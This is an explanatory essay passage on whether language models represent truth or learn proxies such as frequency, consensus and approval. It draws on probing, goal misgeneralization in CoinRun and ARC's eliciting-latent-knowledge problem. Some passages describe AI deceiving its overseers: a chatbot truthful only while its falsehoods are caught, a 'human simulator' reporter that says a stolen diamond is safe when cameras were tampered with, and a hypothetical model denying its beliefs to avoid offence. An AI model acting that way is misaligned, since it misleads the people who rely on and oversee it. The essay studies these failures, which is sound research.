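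- Coherence: the state should respect logic and survive rewording. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup.
- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read the state in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

Researchers require uniformity partly for convenience. A model could track truth in a different way for every subject, but then researchers couldn't read its beliefs on a subject where they didn't already know the answers. A method could look in different layers for simple and complex statements and still meet the requirement, as long as it worked across subjects.

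Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But the effect of changing a belief also depends on the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start recommending the newspaper. This result would show more than a changed answer to a true-or-false question would, because the question about what to take doesn't mention truth.

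In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four requirements. They probed both a model's main stream of activations and its individual attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Large models were accurate, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, as in Ying and colleagues' work. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state's role makes it a belief.

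This is stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because it includes the effects of steering. The moderate coherence weakens the evidence, since a state that changes when someone rewords a sentence is a poor candidate for a belief about the world. Even if the state is accurate and the model uses it, it may not represent truth. The model could rely on a representation of what scientists accept, and tests on settled questions would not distinguish that from a representation of truth.

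Coherence could help researchers tell whether a state represents what is true or what scientists accept, because they can test it without knowing the answer. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities of those two claims should add up to 1. A state that represented what scientists accept should give both claims a low score, because scientists accept neither.

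## How far proxy learning explains the results

Agents that play video games can also learn a proxy for what their developers wanted, and the games let researchers see what the agents learned instead.

### Going right instead of getting the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases like this, where an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal.

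The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same amount in every training level, so it couldn't favour one over the other. When several targets agree on all the training data, which one the agent learns depends on what it learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal if the proxy is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although its training hadn't rewarded colour over shape.

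A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent that kept moving and jumping to the right got the randomly placed coin in 55.5% of levels, because the coin was often in its path. A standard trained agent got it in 59%, and the small difference may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from trying to get the coin.

A few exceptions in the training data can be enough to teach the right goal. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But an agent that had to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

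In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues had already described such cases in theory. They call a system proxy-aligned if it has a goal of its own that correlates with the training objective. This can happen in two simple ways. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for true answers. If the chatbot has learned to aim at sounding like an encyclopedia, it will usually tell the truth as a side effect. If it has learned to aim at people's approval, it may tell the truth as a means to approval, for as long as people catch its falsehoods. They call the second case instrumental alignment.

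An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys brought no reward. If a language model ever came to pursue truth for its own sake without a truth objective, it might do so in the same way, because truth had been useful for earning reward in training, but nobody has shown that this happens.

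Pre-training differs from CoinRun in that it doesn't reward a model for truth, whereas CoinRun rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. Placing the coins randomly taught the agent to go for the coin because the reward moved with it. The equivalent remedy for a text predictor, adding more examples where truth and popular opinion differ, teaches it to predict opinion, because most of the text in those cases follows opinion. CoinRun is a closer analogy for truth probes, since researchers train most of these on labels of "true" and "false".

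### Five stand-ins for truth

The most obvious stand-in for truth is how often people write something. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) describes "overshadowing", in which people have discussed a question so much that models miss small changes to it that make the usual answer nonsensical. Frequency may also explain why models repeat bad science, since many papers may cite a result before anyone retracts it. In an example from *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeated a claim that later work had invalidated.

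Wording can affect a model's judgement more than content does. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), adults in 24 countries favoured a scientist over a spiritual leader as a source of obscure New-Age statements. Language models favoured the spiritual leader, and favoured the scientist only when the text used physics vocabulary.

The table gives one case for each of five stand-ins. The first case is a version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In that puzzle, a contestant picks one of three closed doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant is more likely to win by switching to the third.

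| Stand-in | Where it parts from truth | What a truth-tracker would do | What a proxy-follower would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | A Monty Hall puzzle with glass doors, where the contestant has picked the car | Advise staying | Advise switching, as most texts do |
| Expert consensus | Continental drift in 1930, when most geologists rejected it | Give it more credit than rejected ideas with worse evidence | Treat it like any other rejected idea |
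| Source style | An empty statement reworded in the language of physics | Keep the same verdict | Give it more credit |
| Coherence | Algebra in which all the wrong solutions follow one false rule | Favour the correct solutions | Show no preference |
| Evaluator approval | A tampered camera that shows a stolen diamond still in place | Report the theft | Report that the diamond is safe |

Krestnikov's small models behaved like the proxy-follower in the coherence case, although the measurement could have missed a slight preference for truth. The evidence for the other cases is less direct, because a model can follow one proxy on one subject and a different proxy on others.

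### Direct translators and human simulators

The camera example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in 2021. The paper describes a hypothetical model, the predictor, that takes a plan of action and predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans involve tampering with the cameras. The predictor may represent the tampering internally because this helps it predict the video, but nobody watching the video can see the tampering.

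Developers then train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond safe?" from the predictor's internal state. People provide the correct answers for situations they can understand. The reporter could learn either of two rules:

- a direct translator reads from the predictor's state what is happening and says so;
- a human simulator reads what the cameras will show, works out what a person would conclude from it, and says that.

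If people answered every training question correctly, the two rules give the same answers in training and so have the same loss. They differ only when the camera footage is misleading, which is when people need the reporter.

There are arguments for expecting either rule. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, also from ARC, describes the predictor and the human as having different networks of variables for the same reality. A translator has to match the two networks, which might get harder as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. A simulator has to match only the observations and can fill in the rest with ordinary human reasoning. But the predictor has already computed whether someone tampered with the camera. A translator can reuse that result, while a simulator has to imitate a person's thinking from scratch. Which rule is simpler or faster probably depends on the system.

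Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator if they follow a pattern. Suppose people get 2% of the answers wrong because they always trust the cameras. A perfect simulator predicts every one of these mistakes and has no loss. A perfect translator disagrees with 2% of the answers. Even if it hedges as well as possible, by giving each of its own answers a probability of 98%, its average loss is

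−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.098 nats.

If the mistakes are random, the simulator can't predict them either, so it loses this advantage. Random errors in a training text do less harm than predictable ones for much the same reason.

ARC offered prizes for ways to rule out the simulator. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because a simulator's answers depend only on what the cameras show. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers would then vary just as much without becoming more accurate.

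*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each evaluator is, and then asks it for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. By comparing weak and strong evaluators, the model can learn how judgments get closer to the truth as evaluators improve. But developers have no ideal evaluator to train with, so they depend on the model extending this pattern correctly. The model could instead learn to imitate a slightly better-informed person.

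A language model can simulate many different people, so it might have learned some of both rules. When Llama played historical characters, probes still scored the characters' false beliefs as nearer to false than to true, which doesn't fit the idea that the model simply simulates the current speaker. But Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the character had some influence. For all 15 characters, prompting lowered the scores of falsehoods on the same topics, but the drop was smaller for those the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected.

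### Inferring facts that no text states

A model can't learn an answer from frequency or consensus if nobody has written it down. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tests whether models can infer such answers from scattered evidence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337", one of which was Paris. This was never stated in the training text, and each example gave only one distance or direction. To prevent an easy solution, they used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the labelled places and added random error to the distances.

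When the researchers asked which city the label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average across five cities. It could also use the city's identity to answer a further question. When asked what people commonly eat there, it assigned the correct food a probability of 57%, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The prompt contained no distances, and the model could not reason in writing before answering.

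Other tasks required the model to combine more evidence. The researchers trained models on single tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models weren't good at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave that figure a higher probability. This was enough for the researchers to tell which coin a model had learned from in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. In another task, models that had seen only inputs and outputs of a simple function could often write its definition, and could work backwards from output to input.

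The models did much worse when they were shown up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the models inferred the hidden fact during training, rather than working it out from memorized examples when asked.

These results are hard to explain by frequency, source style or consensus. Coherence could still explain them, because "Paris" is the answer that best fits the distances. If the researchers had changed the distances to match Madrid, the model would presumably have named Madrid. Fitting the answer to the evidence is still truth-tracking as long as the evidence reflects the facts, and it is more than copying what people say. The experiment was easier than learning from ordinary text, because each hidden city had about 5,000 examples in a similar format and none were deliberately misleading. On the hardest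 task, in which the model had to discover a mixture of two unnamed functions, it beat the baseline but often failed.

In *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a dialogue he presents as partly speculative, Owain Evans defends a position between copying and independent judgment. He argues that a model that answers at once is usually combining what many people have written rather than weighing the evidence. It gives more weight to sources that are relevant and similar to those that led to truthful answers in fine-tuning. Like the majority vote among chess players, this fails when almost everyone shares the same bias. Evans adds that such a vote can't be the whole explanation, since models can answer arithmetic questions that appear in no text. If a model reasons in writing first, the reasoning is more likely to determine its answer.

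Evans considers whether a model might weigh evidence during training, by deriving an answer from related facts as it learns to store them compactly. He thinks this is unlikely for complex scientific questions, but *Connecting the Dots* shows that something similar happens for simple questions.

### Models that know only the past

A model trained only on old text could help separate expert consensus from truth, because researchers now know many of the mistakes people made then. Evans proposed such models in *Vintage Large Language Models*, mainly to test forecasting and scientific invention. Telling a modern model to forget what it has learned is not enough because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, later knowledge still affects its answers, especially when its connection to the question is indirect.

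In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. Its answers reflect that period. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, they treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models assign probabilities to answers that people of the past would have given, and talkie's base version did best overall.

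Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model on text from 1700 to 1913 and measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of later events than to those of events before its 1913 cutoff. Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on text about both periods, showed little difference.

These results show that the models predict the writing of their period, as log loss requires, but not whether they represent any of the period's errors as errors. The models' answers alone wouldn't settle this, because a model could represent a belief as wrong and still predict that a writer in 1930 would assert it. Finding out would require using probes or asking the model to weigh the evidence.

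*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) comes closest to such a test, with an experiment on astronomy. De Bernardis trained a 110-million-parameter model on general books after removing passages about modern astronomy, then fine-tuned it on works from before Copernicus, such as Ptolemy's *Almagest*. A language model then judged 1,680 continuations from each version.

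| What the judge found | Before the old astronomy | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any mention of the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clear statement that the Earth moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Clear support for an Earth-centred view | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Astronomical content with no clear position | 41% | 54% |

The model's few statements that the Earth moves are not evidence that it discovered anything. They were more common before it was trained on any astronomy texts, and most of the text it generated was only partly coherent. The general books in its training data included fairly recent ones, and De Bernardis acknowledges that the filter could have missed indirect references to modern astronomy.

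In a second experiment, De Bernardis fine-tuned a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same old works. The training mostly changed which kind of writer the model imitated. The model began to write about epicycles and celestial spheres much more often, and its support for an Earth-centred universe rose mainly for that reason. Among answers written in this old framework, the share that supported an Earth-centred universe stayed about the same.

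Leakage is a problem for larger models too. The 13-billion-parameter model talkie can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its developers also used modern Claude models to turn it into a chatbot, which could affect its judgments. If such a model contradicts a belief from its period, researchers must first check that it did not learn the correction from later text.

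### Models that question what they have learned

A model might overcome the errors in its training text by reasoning about them. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines truth-seeking as this ability to challenge one's learned beliefs. Its example is "LatGPT", a hypothetical chatbot trained on church texts in 1543 and asked whether Copernicus is right. If LatGPT thinks he probably is but denies it to avoid angering a clergyman, it is dishonest. If it rejects his theory because the Pope does, it is honest but not truth-seeking. A truth-seeking version would ask what the theory predicts and compare it with astronomical observations.

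The post tests for several ways in which models fall short of this. Its test for confirmation bias doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. If a model gives each of many claims a probability of 70% before reasoning about them, its probabilities should still average 70% afterwards, because good reasons should raise some and lower others by equal amounts overall. If they average 80%, the reasoning tends to confirm what the model already favoured.

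If models had a single general tendency to seek truth, training that improved one measure should improve the others. The post found little sign of this. When the researchers trained on one measure and tested on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Across different prompts, accuracy in forecasting events did not correlate with accuracy in judging academic papers. Rewarding a model for mentioning points that people had raised about a question, without penalising it for adding others, did help more widely. But this seemed to make the model better at thinking of considerations, with no obvious improvement in how well it judged them.

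This fits the view that models learn separate habits that each work in some settings, but flaws in the measures could also explain this. Several measures rely on a language model as judge. The researchers checked one of the more successful measures, which tests consistency, against users' votes for their favourite chatbot answers. Those votes are a form of approval, which is itself one of the proxies for truth. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

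### What would count against the account

Proxy learning is a good explanation for imitative falsehoods, the early probes' failure on negated sentences, and the small models' failure to filter out coherent errors.

Proxy learning explains the hidden city result less well. It also doesn't easily explain why the small models preferred correct solutions to equally common random errors, since neither frequency nor source style can account for that preference. It can explain the preference only by switching to a different proxy, such as coherence or whatever is easiest to learn.

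One could also explain the later rise in truthfulness among larger base models by switching the proxy from frequency to the imitation of reliable sources. That explanation may well be true, but with five proxies to choose from, and the option of combining them, someone can explain almost any result after the fact.

The research on overshadowing has a similar difficulty. *Large language models and scientific discourse* compares people and models on a newly invented version of the Monty Hall puzzle. People and models answer very differently, but the paper predicts that models will soon match people's answers, and argues that the intelligence is in the humans either way. If both failure and success support that conclusion, the puzzle can't test it. Researchers could test it better by using puzzles that nobody has published or discussed, and predicting in advance how a model that relies on human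 discussion should do.

The hypothesis that models track truth can be just as flexible as the proxy hypothesis, because someone who believes it can blame each mistake on missing evidence or limited capacity. If a proxy agreed with the truth on every question, and would still have agreed with it had the facts been different, a model that followed the proxy would be tracking the truth, and the two hypotheses would no longer differ.

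The proxy-learning explanation can be tested only if researchers first name the proxy and calculate how a model that followed nothing else would score. In CoinRun, such a baseline for "go right" showed that a success rate of 59% meant very little. Many truth probes have no such baseline for frequency or consensus.

Researchers could use a model trained on text from before 1931 to test whether a probe tracks only expert consensus. They would list claims that most experts of the time rejected but that later turned out to be right, such as continental drift. They would pair each one with a claim on a similar subject that was equally unpopular but wrong, then compare the scores from a probe trained on uncontroversial facts. If the probe tracks only consensus, the correct claim should score higher in about half the pairs. With 200 independent pairs, chance would give a share between 43% and 57%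 about 19 times out of 20, so a result of 65% would count strongly against consensus as the explanation.

A result near 50% would be harder to interpret, because the model might have been too weak to use the evidence or the text might have contained too little of it. The researchers would need to show that the same model can draw conclusions from scattered evidence when no expert opinion conflicts with it, perhaps with a version of the hidden-city task.

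Even a high score could result from which texts survived. Evans points out that what people preserve from the past depends on what they later care about. Libraries may have kept and digitised more of the writing in favour of ideas that turned out to be right, so a model might favour those ideas simply because its training data contained more arguments for them. The researchers would therefore have to match the pairs for how often and how favourably the surviving texts discuss each claim, as well as for what experts thought of it.
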